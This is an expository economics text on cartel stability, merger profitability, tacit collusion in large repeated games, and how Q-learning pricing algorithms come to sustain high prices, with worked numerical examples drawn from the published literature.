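With 91 members the left side is 11,011, and with 92 it is 9,200, so 92 of the hundred sellers must join for the merger to be profitable. The table gives profits as multiples of the original Nash profit. Its last column shows what members would earn if they made the most profitable joint cut in output and outsiders did not change theirs.

| Members | Margin after merger | Profit per member | Profit per outsider | Profit per member, outsiders fixed |
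|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.08 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| 91 | 0.091 | 0.93 | 84 | 23.3 |
| 92 | 0.100 | 1.11 | 102 | 23.5 |
| 99 | 0.333 | 11.4 | 1,133 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 25.5 | – | 25.5 |

The merged firm has the same unit cost as any outsider, so in the new equilibrium it produces the same amount as one of them. If 50 of 100 sellers merge, their combined share falls from half the market to 1/51, and the outsiders replace most of the output they cut.

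Reisinger and Zenger show in *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition* that a merger's effect on price depends only on the number of firms and the market share of the smaller partner. The margin in the table therefore rises slowly at first, when each new member is a tiny firm. Once 99 sellers have merged, the last outsider has grown to half the market, and absorbing it raises the margin from a third to a half.

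The threshold of 92 assumes that outsiders can expand without limit at constant cost. If they have no spare capacity, the last column applies and two members are enough. The last column also applies until outsiders adjust, so a coalition might profit for a while even if it would lose in the new equilibrium.

The order of moves also affects what a group can earn. Shaffer's *Stable cartels with a Cournot fringe* studies a cartel surrounded by outsiders that choose quantities. If the group can commit to its output before the outsiders choose theirs, its best total output in the hundred-seller market is 1/2, whatever its size. Each member then earns 1/(4*k*(101 − *k*)), which always exceeds the Nash profit. With 92 members this is 3.1 times the Nash profit, compared with 1.1 times when all sellers choose at once. But only a group of at least 51 gains by holding output back, while a smaller group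 gains by producing more than its members did before colluding, which lowers the price.

Coalitions do better when sellers set prices and their products differ. Deneckere and Davidson showed in 1985 that mergers in such markets benefit the firms that merge, although outsiders gain even more. When the group raises its prices, some of its customers move to the outsiders, who respond by raising their own prices. In Cournot competition, outsiders instead hurt the group by expanding output, which pushes the price back down.

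In the logit market, the margin formula μ/(1 − *s*) also holds for a group that sets its members' prices jointly, where *s* is the group's combined share of buyers. If negligible sellers acting alone charge a margin of 0.25, a group that serves 10% of buyers after raising its prices charges 0.28, and one that serves half charges 0.50. Negligible outsiders barely raise their prices in response, but they don't cut them. This market has no equivalent of the 92-seller threshold, though a group with a negligible share of buyers still has a negligible effect.

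### Staying outside the cartel

Even when a coalition would benefit all its members, each seller may prefer that the others form it. In the Cournot market, a seller that leaves a merger of all hundred earns 0.111 instead of 0.0025, or 44 times as much, even after the other 99 adjust their output. The economist George Stigler observed in 1950 that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

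Sellers are still tempted to operate independently when they have a second cartel to join. d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz consider a Cournot market divided between two rival cartels. With a hundred sellers, no seller wants to switch cartels only when each cartel has fifty members. Each seller then earns 0.0022, nearly 23 times the Nash profit and not far below the 0.0025 it would earn in a single cartel. But this division is stable only if every seller must belong to one of the two cartels. A seller that could compete alone against both would earn 0.0625.

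The gain from leaving has to be weighed against the fall in price that leaving causes. In the model of d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, *k* of *n* identical firms form a cartel and set the price. The others, known as the *fringe*, take that price as given and produce until their marginal cost reaches it. Firms outside always earn more than members, but each member's profit rises as the cartel grows. Write π_in(*k*) for a member's profit and π_out(*k*) for an outsider's. The cartel is *stable* if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join:

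π_out(*k* − 1) ≤ π_in(*k*) and π_in(*k* + 1) ≤ π_out(*k*)

d’Aspremont and colleagues prove that a market with finitely many firms always has a stable cartel. Start with a cartel of one, which its only member has no reason to leave. If an outsider wants to join, let it. The enlarged cartel is then safe from departures, because the newcomer has just shown that membership is better than staying out, and all members are alike. Repeating this step leads either to a cartel that nobody else wants to join or to one that includes every firm. In a continuum of firms the argument fails. One firm's departure leaves the price unchanged, so every member would rather be outside.

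The theorem does not say how large the stable cartel is. In one example, market demand at price *p* is *n*(1 − *p*) and a firm that produces *q* has a total cost of *q*²/2. The only stable cartel then has three members, for any market of at least four firms. If α is the cartel's share of the firms, the profits are

π_in = 1/(2(4 − α²)) and π_out = 2/(4 − α²)²

In this example with a hundred firms, a cartel of all of them raises the price from 0.5 to 0.667 and each firm's profit from 0.125 to 0.167. But a firm that left would earn 0.219, so the cartel is unstable. The only stable cartel has three firms. It barely changes the price, and its members earn 0.12503, about 0.02% more than under competition. Even this gain disappears as *n* grows.

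It is less clear how general this is. d'Aspremont and colleagues left open whether one firm's exit always has a small effect in a large market. They cite a 1977 note in which Postlewaite and Roberts argue that large cartels are unstable under a continuity condition similar to the one in their theorem on price-taking. They also cite Kevin Roberts, who argued that firms may keep some market power even in the limit by exploiting irregularities in the economy.

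The stability test also assumes that firms leave one at a time and expect everyone else to stay. A firm that expects its own exit to lead others to leave might prefer to remain. In the hundred-firm example, each firm earns 0.167 as a member of the full cartel. A firm that leaves earns 0.219 if the other 99 stay together, but only 0.125 if the cartel collapses.

Joseph Stiglitz raised a related objection in the discussion printed with d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz's chapter. He argued that if firms meet repeatedly, cartel members can credibly threaten to punish those who leave. Gabszewicz replied with a model in which each firm has limited capacity. In this model, a small defector barely lowers the cartel's price, and under some conditions the cartel does better to ignore the defector than to punish it.

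## Tacit collusion in large repeated games

Stiglitz's objection does not depend on a formal cartel. Sellers that meet repeatedly may be able to hold output down by tacit collusion alone.

Sellers could collude tacitly with a *trigger strategy*. Each produces its share of the joint-monopoly output until one deviates, and then all produce the Nash output forever. The threat is credible because the Nash output is each seller's best choice when the others produce it too.

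Whether the threat deters a seller depends on its *discount factor* δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. A seller that colludes earns πᴹ in every round. A seller that deviates earns a larger profit πᴰ once and the Nash profit πᴺ in every later round. Colluding is worth at least as much if

πᴹ/(1 − δ) ≥ πᴰ + δπᴺ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

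δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᴹ)/(πᴰ − πᴺ)

In the Cournot market with *a* − *c* = 1, πᴹ is 1/(4*n*) and πᴺ is 1/(*n* + 1)². While the other *n* − 1 sellers each produce 1/(2*n*), a deviating seller with output *q* has a margin of (*n* + 1)/(2*n*) − *q*. It does best to produce (*n* + 1)/(4*n*), which earns it (*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²). Substituting the three profits and cancelling a common factor of (*n* − 1)² gives the critical discount factor:

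δ ≥ (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*)

The minimum discount factor δ needed to sustain collusion is 0.53 for two sellers, 0.75 for ten, 0.96 for a hundred and 0.996 for a thousand. Larger groups need more patience, but a group of any size can collude if δ is close enough to 1. At an interest rate of 5% a year, sellers that choose output once a year have a discount factor of 0.95, which is enough for up to 76 of them to collude. If they choose daily, it is 0.99986, which is enough for about 29,000.

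The threshold rises with *n* because the gain from deviating does. But a small firm may be unable to expand fiftyfold, as one of a hundred sellers would be tempted to do. If each seller can produce at most twice its collusive output, the critical discount factor is about 0.5, whether there are a hundred sellers or a million. *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) shows that, in general, collusion in Cournot markets can survive as the number of firms grows without limit if and only if demand grows at the same rate and the Cournot price stays strictly below the highest marginal cost a firm can reach, so that firms can't profitably expand forever. *Dynamic Behaviour in Large Markets for Differentiated Products* (1987) similarly finds that when products differ, equilibria of repeated play need not converge to competition as firms multiply, although single-round equilibria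 always do.

Trigger strategies illustrate a more general result, the *folk theorem*. If players are patient enough and can observe one another well enough, repeated play can support any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than a single-round Nash equilibrium would. Producing the Nash output in every round is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that collusion is possible but doesn't imply that sellers will collude. Some pricing programs learn by trial and error to punish deviations, as the next section describes.

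### Noise and the visibility of one seller

Strict trigger strategies are fragile when sellers make mistakes. If each one accidentally overproduces in 1% of rounds, a hundred sellers have a 63% chance of ending their collusion in any round, and a thousand are almost certain to. Sellers could overlook small excesses, but then one could cheat slightly and pass it off as an accident.

*A Folk Theorem under Anonymity* argues that anonymity alone does not prevent cooperation, and treats noisy observation as a separate problem. The theorems that rule out collusion in large groups, known as *anti-folk theorems*, mostly rely on noise.

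Green (1980) proved one of the earliest results showing that tacit collusion fails when there are many firms. It covers trigger strategies in which firms watch a market-wide signal such as the price. The signal must be noisy enough that a change in output by a small share of firms only slightly changes the probabilities of different prices. One firm among many then has too little effect on the signal for the others to respond to it. Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, extended the argument to every equilibrium with credible threats, as long as the signal depends only on the proportion of players taking each action. Under some further conditions, play in each round must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

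In both models, sellers watch only an aggregate. In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998), one large player observes each small player separately, but with noise. If the large player's number of possible actions stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria still converge to those of a market with a continuum of small players, because a large player with only a few actions cannot tailor its response to each small one. The theorem does not cover a platform that can suspend any combination of its *n* sellers, because its number of possible responses, 2ⁿ, grows with *n*.

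Noise limits how many players can noticeably affect a collective outcome at once. In *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky define a player's influence as how much its action can change the probability of the outcome. They prove that influence is greatest under simple majority rule, but even then each player's influence fades as the group grows, as in the earlier coin-tossing example. *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* applies the same idea to repeated play. If few players can noticeably affect what happens later, most have no reason to give up profit today.

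Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, put a number on this using differential privacy. Their version applies to the signals that players see, and it lets a change in one player's action add up to γ to the probability of any set of signals, on top of the usual factor of exp(ε). With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no player in any round can gain more than

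η = (δ/(1 − δ))(ε + γ)

by switching to a different action for that round. The proof compares what a deviation earns now with what it can cost later. Future payoffs per round also lie between 0 and 1, and the deviation barely changes the probabilities of the signals that determine them. The expected punishment is therefore at most of order ε + γ per round, and the factor δ/(1 − δ) adds it up over all later rounds.

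Suppose 10,000 Cournot sellers can each produce up to 1/10,000, and random demand shifts the price with a standard deviation of 0.05, a tenth of the joint-monopoly margin. One seller can move the price by at most 0.0001, which changes the probability of any set of prices by at most about 0.0008. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 99 × 0.0008, or about 8% of the range of a seller's possible profits. Under joint monopoly, a seller could gain about 25% of that range by doubling its output, so joint monopoly can't be an equilibrium. With exact observation, a discount factor of about 0.5 would be enough to sustain it.

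The bound is weaker when sellers are more patient. At δ = 0.999 it rises to 80%, which no longer rules out joint monopoly. With daily rounds and 5% annual interest, the bound rules out joint monopoly only for groups of more than about 230,000 sellers. All these theorems fix δ and let the market grow, whereas the folk theorem fixes the market and lets δ approach 1. Neither approach alone is enough to determine what happens in a large market of patient sellers.

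### Sellers that never collude

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, suppose that some players always take the same action, and that nobody knows exactly how many do. In their Cournot example, these stubborn firms always produce the static Nash output, perhaps because they don't realise the others are colluding. If each firm is stubborn with some fixed, independent probability, the industry's total profit goes to zero as the number of firms grows. This holds for any discount factor, even if every firm can see every other firm's output.

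Stubborn firms produce more than colluding firms and sell at the same price, so they earn more. A colluding firm could imitate them. Its rivals would then see one more firm producing the Nash output, but they were already unsure how many to expect, and one more hardly changes the picture. Let Δ be the distance between the probability distribution of the number of stubborn firms and the same distribution shifted up by one. In a very large market, their inequality reduces to

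*m*² ≤ Δ

where *m* is the average margin. If the average number of stubborn firms is three, Δ is about 0.22 and the margin can be at most 0.47, already below the joint-monopoly level of 0.5. With an average of a hundred, it can be at most 0.2.

The result requires uncertainty about how many firms are stubborn. If everyone knew that exactly three were, a fourth firm acting the same way would stand out. The result also requires anonymity, meaning that a firm's profit depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. This fits a market with a single price, where retaliation against one seller also hurts every other seller.

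*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) drops this assumption. Cooperation can survive stubborn players if the others can punish defectors without punishing the rest of the population as severely. For example, in a large group that relies on voluntary contributions to a public good, compulsory fines on non-contributors can sustain cooperation even when some people never contribute, whereas payments to contributors are not enough. A seller whose pricing program follows a fixed competitive rule would count as a stubborn player. A later section covers a related case, in which one seller defects to a no-regret rule, a learning method that does about as well as the best fixed action.

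### How much information a large group needs

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) lets patience, the number of players and the quality of monitoring vary together. It begins with a signal that shows each round whether anyone defected. If players never defect by accident, this one bit of information per round can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each player knows that its own defection would change the signal. If players sometimes defect by accident, someone in a large group does so almost every round, so one more defection rarely changes the signal.

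In their model, player *i* chooses an action, and chance turns it into an outcome *x*ᵢ, independently of the other players. For instance, a seller may intend to restrain its output but overproduce in 10% of rounds because of a fault. Everyone then sees a signal *Y*, which depends on the full list of outcomes *X*. The *mutual information* *I*(*X*;*Y*) measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcomes. The *channel capacity* is the most information that the signal can carry, given the actions players might choose:

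*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*)

With *N* players, *C*/*N* is the information available per player. If it is small compared with 1 − δ, so that the ratio (1 − δ)*N*/*C* is large, no equilibrium can sustain much cooperation. The average amount that a player could gain by deviating in a single round is at most

*k*√(δ*C*/((1 − δ)*N*))

where *k* depends on the range of payoffs and the amount of noise. The proof combines two facts about information. If one player's action has a large effect on the signal, the signal must contain a lot of information about that player's outcome. And because the outcomes are independent, the amounts of information about all the individual players add up to no more than *C*. So on average each player's share is at most *C*/*N*, and its influence on the signal is correspondingly small.

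A market-wide price contains little information, no matter how many sellers there are. In the earlier example, with total output between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in the price, *C* is at most about 3.3 bits per round whether there are a hundred sellers or a million. If everyone can see whether each seller restrained its output, *C* can approach one bit per seller, and *C*/*N* need not fall as the market grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention eBay and Airbnb ratings as systems of this kind.

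The capacity bound rules out outcomes only in very large markets. If 10% of actions go wrong, *k* is more than ten times the range of payoffs, so the ratio (1 − δ)*N*/*C* has to exceed 100 before the bound excludes anything. With daily rounds and 5% interest, ruling out joint monopoly in the example would take tens of millions of sellers. Pai and colleagues' bound requires only about 230,000 because it uses the smoothness of the noise in this signal, while the capacity bound holds for every signal that carries the same amount of information.

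The theorem also assumes that players make mistakes independently, which is questionable for software. Sellers that run the same program may well make mistakes together, for example when it misreads the same demand data. If players fall into groups of *K* whose mistakes are related, the theorem still holds, but with *KC* in place of *C*. If the mistakes of all *N* players are related, the factor *N* cancels and the bound no longer tightens as the market grows.

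### Audits and price wars

Sugaya and Wolitzky use random audits to show that their condition is close to the best possible. In each round, the group publicly learns each player's outcome with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and learns nothing about the rest. A folk theorem then holds if (1 − δ)*N* log *N*/*C* goes to zero, which differs from the condition in the impossibility result only by the factor log *N*. With a fixed audit probability, *C* grows in proportion to *N*, so only this factor makes collusion harder to sustain in larger groups. Log *N* is 1.5 times as large for a million sellers as for 10,000.

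The proof divides time into long blocks. Each player builds up a score from the audits of its own actions, and the score determines how well it does in the next block. Usually, one player's bad score does not affect anyone else. But if a player's score becomes too extreme to be matched by a reward or penalty in the next block, everyone's behaviour has to change for the rest of the current block. With more players, this is more likely to happen, which is why the log *N* appears.

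The paper's real-world example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. The federation monitors its members' sales. Producers who break the rules can have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and may face fines, legal action or eventually the loss of their farms. The government authorizes this cartel, so it is not a case of tacit collusion. But it shows that thousands of small producers can restrain output when someone monitors them individually and punishes only the offenders.

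Collective punishment is much less effective in large groups. A price war, the standard example, hurts sellers that kept to the high price as much as the one that undercut it. Sugaya and Wolitzky study a broad class of equilibria in which players' future payoffs move in fixed proportion to one another. They prove that these equilibria can sustain cooperation only if 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to *N*, even if everyone observes every outcome.

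The best collective scheme is typically a test that punishes everyone if too few players behave well. Suppose that each of *N* sellers overproduces by accident with probability π. The number that behave well is then roughly normal, with a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)*N*). If the group starts a price war when this number is *z* standard deviations below average, with a total cost of *w* to each seller, two conditions must hold:

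φ(*z*)*w*/√(π(1 − π)*N*) ≥ *g*

Φ(−*z*)*w* ≤ *ū*

Here *g* is the gain from cheating, *ū* is the range of possible profits in a round, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The upper line requires the threat of a price war to deter cheating, given that a cheater has probability φ(*z*)/√(π(1 − π)*N*) of triggering one. The lower line requires the expected cost of accidental price wars, which occur with probability Φ(−*z*), to be no more than the sellers could possibly earn.

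As *N* grows, the chance that one seller's deviation triggers a price war shrinks relative to the chance that a war starts by accident. The group can restore the ratio by making wars rarer, but then each seller's deviation is so unlikely to cause one that only an enormous penalty would deter it. The penalty can't exceed *ū*/(1 − δ), the value of losing the whole range of profits forever.

The table applies these conditions to sellers that gain a quarter of the profit range by cheating, as in the example with limited capacity, and that accidentally overproduce in 10% of rounds. The interest rate is 5% a year.

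| Length of a round | Approximate 1/(1 − δ) | Largest group that price wars can discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 20 | 760 |
| Month | 240 | 1,500 |
| Day | 7,300 | 2,700 |
| Minute | 10 million | 5,200 |
| Second | 630 million | 6,600 |

Even these figures are generous, because they are calculated as if a price war cost sellers the whole range of profits instead of just the gains from collusion. The limits also depend strongly on how often sellers make mistakes. If mistakes happen in only 1% of rounds, price wars with daily rounds could discipline about 24,000 sellers instead of 2,700.

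### Faster repricing and scraped prices

Pricing software can change both δ and *C*. A program that reprices every minute shortens each round, so 1 − δ falls and a deviation earns less before rivals can respond. With exact observation, unlimited capacity and the trigger strategy, moving from daily to minute-by-minute rounds raises the largest possible colluding group from 29,000 sellers to about 42 million. With price wars and noisy behaviour, the same change only about doubles the limit, as the table shows.

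Even that gain depends on every round bringing a new, equally informative signal, but a minute of sales data contains much less information about rivals' behaviour than a day's data does. Suppose sellers infer one another's actions from a price or sales figure that random demand disturbs continuously. Once rounds are short, halving their length halves both 1 − δ and the information *C* in each round. The ratio (1 − δ)*N*/*C* then stays the same, so faster repricing does not relax the limit.

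Shorter rounds can even make collusion harder. Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss a 2007 theorem by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in which two firms observe each other's actions with noise whose variance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ) as rounds get shorter. For threats of collective punishment to work, 1/(1 − δ) would have to grow exponentially with this variance, but it grows only linearly. When rounds become very short, even two firms can no longer sustain collusion through price wars.

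Price scraping, in which programs automatically collect rivals' posted prices, may avoid this problem. A posted price can be observed exactly, however briefly it stays up, so shorter rounds need not reduce the information it carries. Scraping also replaces one market-wide signal with a separate signal for each seller, which lets *C* grow in proportion to *N*. It is less useful if sellers can give secret discounts, or if they compete by choosing quantities that nobody posts. A vendor that collects its clients' private sales data could supply the missing information. The vendor has to add information that the market lacked, because the capacity bound still holds if it only pools existing data, even when only a mediator sees the signal and privately advises each player. A later section describes a folk theorem for vendors that provide such guidance.

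Even with better information, sellers still need a way to punish one seller without hurting the rest. In a market with a single price, they can't lower the price for the offender alone. They could instead shift market share, with the offender cutting its output for a while and the others expanding theirs, but this works only if the offender accepts the smaller share. A platform that can demote or remove listings can punish the offender without its cooperation.

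## How Q-learning sellers come to charge high prices

Theorems about repeated play describe strategies that could keep prices high, but not how sellers would find them. Pricing software may have to learn them by trial and error. Most simulations of this process use Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an unfamiliar environment.

### Learning one cell at a time

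A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face, known as a *state*, and a column for each *action*, here a price it can charge. In most pricing simulations the state is the list of prices that all sellers charged in the previous round. Each cell holds *Q*(*s*, *p*), the seller's current estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges price *p* in state *s* and then makes what look like the best choices in every later round. After each round, the seller updates the one cell it has just used. In the version that Calvano and colleagues use, the rule is

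*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is the highest estimate in that state's row, over all the prices *p*′ the seller could charge next. The discount factor δ again gives the weight on the next round's profit. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

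For a worked example, take the two-seller logit market from the first section, where the static Nash price is about 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price about 1.92, and allow only those two prices. A seller's profit per round is then:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Seller charges 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The lower price earns more in a single round whatever the rival does, but two sellers at 1.92 do better than two at 1.47.

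Suppose that both sellers charged 1.92 in the last round. In that state, one seller's estimates are 6.00 for charging 1.92 again and 6.10 for cutting to 1.47. It therefore cuts, while its rival stays at 1.92, and it earns 0.37. In the new state, where it has just undercut its rival, its highest estimate is only 5.00, because in the past the rival has usually responded with a cut of its own. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate for cutting is

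0.85 × 6.10 + 0.15 × (0.37 + 0.95 × 5.00) = 5.95

The estimate for 1.92 is still 6.00 because the seller did not use that cell. The next time both sellers have charged 1.92, this seller will keep its price high. It has learned to avoid a price cut that leads to a worse state, even though the formula has no term for punishment.

A seller that always charged the price with the highest estimate might never try a better one. The usual remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration. With probability ε the seller picks a price at random, and otherwise it makes the *greedy* choice, the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues let exploration fade over time according to

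ε = exp(−β*t*)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and β is the rate of decay. In their main experiment β is 0.000004, so a seller still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

A lone Q-learner in a stable environment eventually finds the best policy if it keeps trying every price in every state. This is not guaranteed with two learners, because each changes its behaviour while the other is learning. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran simulations and then checked whether the sellers' strategies had stopped changing and how good those strategies were.

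### The two-seller experiment

Their sellers could choose among 15 prices, spaced evenly from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller remembered one round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 cells. The initial estimate for each price was the profit it would bring against a rival choosing at random. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of α and β. Each session continued until neither seller had changed its greedy choice in any state for 100,000 rounds.

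Nearly all sessions reached that point, after about 400,000 to several million rounds. The average collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination of α and β, and 0.85 in the main experiment. Prices were almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. Although the sellers were identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the others, they charged different prices or repeated a cycle of prices, usually two rounds long.

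To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues took sellers that had finished learning and forced one to undercut the other for one round, while the rival followed the strategy it had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to 1.54, whether the original cut was large or small. Both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. Because of this response, the deviation was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. The deviating seller typically lost 3–4% of its discounted profit, or 0.6 to 0.8 of one round's profit at δ = 0.95.

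After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. A system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not do this. The sellers also did much worse when Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions for punishment. Without memory, their index was only slightly above 0.12, a level that could arise because the price grid lacked the exact Nash price. When δ was 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the index was 0.16.

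The sellers never learned unforgiving trigger strategies, which their own random exploration would soon have set off. They learned strategies that led back to high prices from almost any state. In 92% of sessions, the sellers would have returned to their long-run prices from any of the 225 states.

In about half of the sessions, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path they followed. On average, a seller could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best response. The sellers were further from optimal in states they rarely visited.

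Prices also stayed high under several changes to the market, each tested separately. The index was 0.71 when one seller's unit cost was a quarter of the other's, and 0.70 with a grid of 100 prices. Random swings in demand reduced it to between 0.70 and 0.80. It fell furthest, to below 0.6, when a seller entered and left the market at random. In that case, the sellers reached an equilibrium in fewer than 10% of sessions, and punishments were often too mild to deter undercutting.

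### Sellers that take turns

Calvano and colleagues had both sellers set their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considered this unlikely in practice and had the sellers take turns instead. They sell identical goods at no cost, all buyers go to the cheaper one, and demand at price *p* is 1 − *p*. Because a price stays in force for two rounds, the update rule counts the profit from both:

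*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + α[π₁ + δπ₂ + δ² max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here π₁ is the profit before the rival responds and π₂ is the profit after. The state is the rival's current price, so a seller with seven possible prices has a Q-table of only 49 cells. The seller doesn't need to record earlier prices, because the rival's current price already affects what the seller will earn.

Patient sellers that take turns setting prices need not end up at the static Nash price, even if they compete. Klein's competitive benchmark is a cycle in which they undercut each other step by step until the price reaches zero, and then one of them raises it again. With seven possible prices, the cycle runs through 4/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Each seller earns an average of 0.061 per round, about half the 0.125 it would earn at the joint-monopoly price of 0.5.

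When Klein's sellers had only a few possible prices, they often settled into an equilibrium with profits above this benchmark, and forcing one seller to deviate again led to punishment and then recovery. With more possible prices, the sellers increasingly fell into cycles in which prices dropped gradually and then jumped. Average prices in these cycles were above the competitive benchmark, but the cycles were generally not equilibria, so at least one seller could have earned more with a different strategy. Learned punishment therefore explains only some of the high prices, even in this simple market.

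### Rival explanations

Some economists doubt that punishment is the main explanation in the simultaneous market either. According to *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026), Abada and Lambin simulated Q-learning sellers in an energy market with storage and attributed the seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration. A seller might try a price cut only a few times, when its rival happens to be charging a low price, and wrongly conclude that price cuts are never profitable. Once exploration fades, the seller has no chance to correct the mistake.

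Calvano and colleagues' results are hard to explain entirely in this way. Their sellers tended to earn most when exploration was extensive, although profits fell if it went on for too long. According to *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025), Abada and colleagues later objected that Calvano and colleagues had tested for punishment with a single-round price cut. But Calvano and colleagues had also forced cuts that lasted five rounds, with similar results. The experiment with random entry fits Abada and Lambin's account better, because profits stayed well above the competitive level even though punishment was weak.

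Banchio and Mantegazza propose a different mechanism, *spontaneous coupling*, in which sellers that rarely explore make related errors and so begin to change their prices together. Suppose that in the two-price market neither seller has any memory and both count only the current round's profit, so each keeps just two estimates. For both sellers, these are 0.26 for charging 1.47 and 0.25 for charging 1.92. They start at 1.47 and earn 0.22 each, which lowers their estimate for that price to 0.254 and then to 0.249. Both now switch to 1.92, earn 0.34 each and stay there. If only one had switched, it would have earned 0.12 and gone back, so the learning rule reinforces the switch only when both sellers make it together.

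When both sellers charge 1.92, a seller that experiments with 1.47 earns 0.37, but each experiment moves its estimate of the profit at 1.47 only 15% of the way towards 0.37. Its estimate for 1.92 is 0.34, and it needs nine such experiments before its estimate for 1.47 is higher. When it then cuts its price, its rival's profit falls to 0.12, and the rival soon cuts too. Both then earn 0.22, their estimates for 1.47 fall, and the cycle can start again. The sellers spend long periods at high prices without either punishing the other.

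Asker, Fershtman and Pakes emphasise that this is possible because Q-learning sellers do not learn from forgone payoffs, the profits that other prices would have earned. After the first round at 1.92, a seller that also worked out what it would have earned at 1.47 would raise its estimate for 1.47 from 0.249 to 0.267. Its new estimate for 1.92 would be only 0.264, so it would return to the low price at once. Asker and colleagues call such learning *synchronous*, because it updates many estimates together, and ordinary Q-learning *asynchronous*. They found that synchronous learning can make prices more competitive. However, a seller needs a model of demand to work out forgone profits, and ordinary Q-learning does not require one.

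Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that Asker and colleagues' asynchronous sellers explored mechanically, whereas the sellers in their own earlier work had explored at random. A seller can be made to explore mechanically by starting it with estimates that are far too high. Each price it tries then looks worse than the untried ones, so it works through the alternatives without any random choice. Calvano and colleagues maintain that asynchronous sellers that explore at random learn *genuine* collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments. Collusion is *spurious* if the sellers have merely failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

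The memory test supports this reply for the market that Calvano and colleagues studied. Sellers without memory still could not learn from forgone payoffs and could have coupled, but they earned little more than the Nash profit. This result does not rule out coupling in markets where sellers explore less, as Banchio and Mantegazza expect.

### When a high price locks in

Once exploration ends, a high price can persist whether the collusion is genuine or spurious. If both sellers keep charging the same price *p* and each earns π per round, each of them keeps updating the same cell, and the learning rule reduces to

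*Q* ← *Q* + α[π − (1 − δ)*Q*]

The estimate moves steadily towards π/(1 − δ), the value of earning π forever. At a price of 1.92, this is 0.34/0.05 = 6.8. In the worked example, the seller's estimates were 6.00 for keeping its price high and 5.95 for cutting it. If both sellers have these estimates when exploration stops, the estimate for keeping the price high rises towards 6.8 and the estimate for cutting it never changes, so both sellers charge 1.92 permanently.

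More generally, a price *p* locks in if the seller's estimate for every alternative is below both π/(1 − δ) and the current estimate for *p*. The estimates for the alternatives need not be accurate. The estimate for undercutting may be low because the rival punishes price cuts or because the seller has hardly ever tried one.

Chica and colleagues prove results of this kind for any number of sellers and any finite set of prices. They also show that sellers reach the conditions for lock-in with positive probability, and they calculate a lower bound on that probability. In one version, all estimates start at zero, and for a limited time the sellers explore by choosing prices with higher estimates more often. The bound comes from one possible history, in which every seller happens to charge the same high price throughout this period. That price then has a positive estimate while all others are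 still at zero, so the sellers never change their price.

Such a history can be very unlikely. With two sellers, two prices and ten rounds of exploration, each seller has at least an even chance of choosing the high price in each round, so the history has a probability of at least (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. With 15 prices, this lower bound falls to about 3 in 10²⁴. Other histories can also lead to lock-in, so the probability of lock-in may be far higher, but the theorem does not imply that it is common. The competitive price can lock in by the same kind of accident.

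Chica and colleagues also identify estimates that produce punishment strategies, including trigger strategies, which can be equilibria if sellers are patient enough. Other estimates produce what they call naive collusion, which involves no punishment and is generally not an equilibrium.

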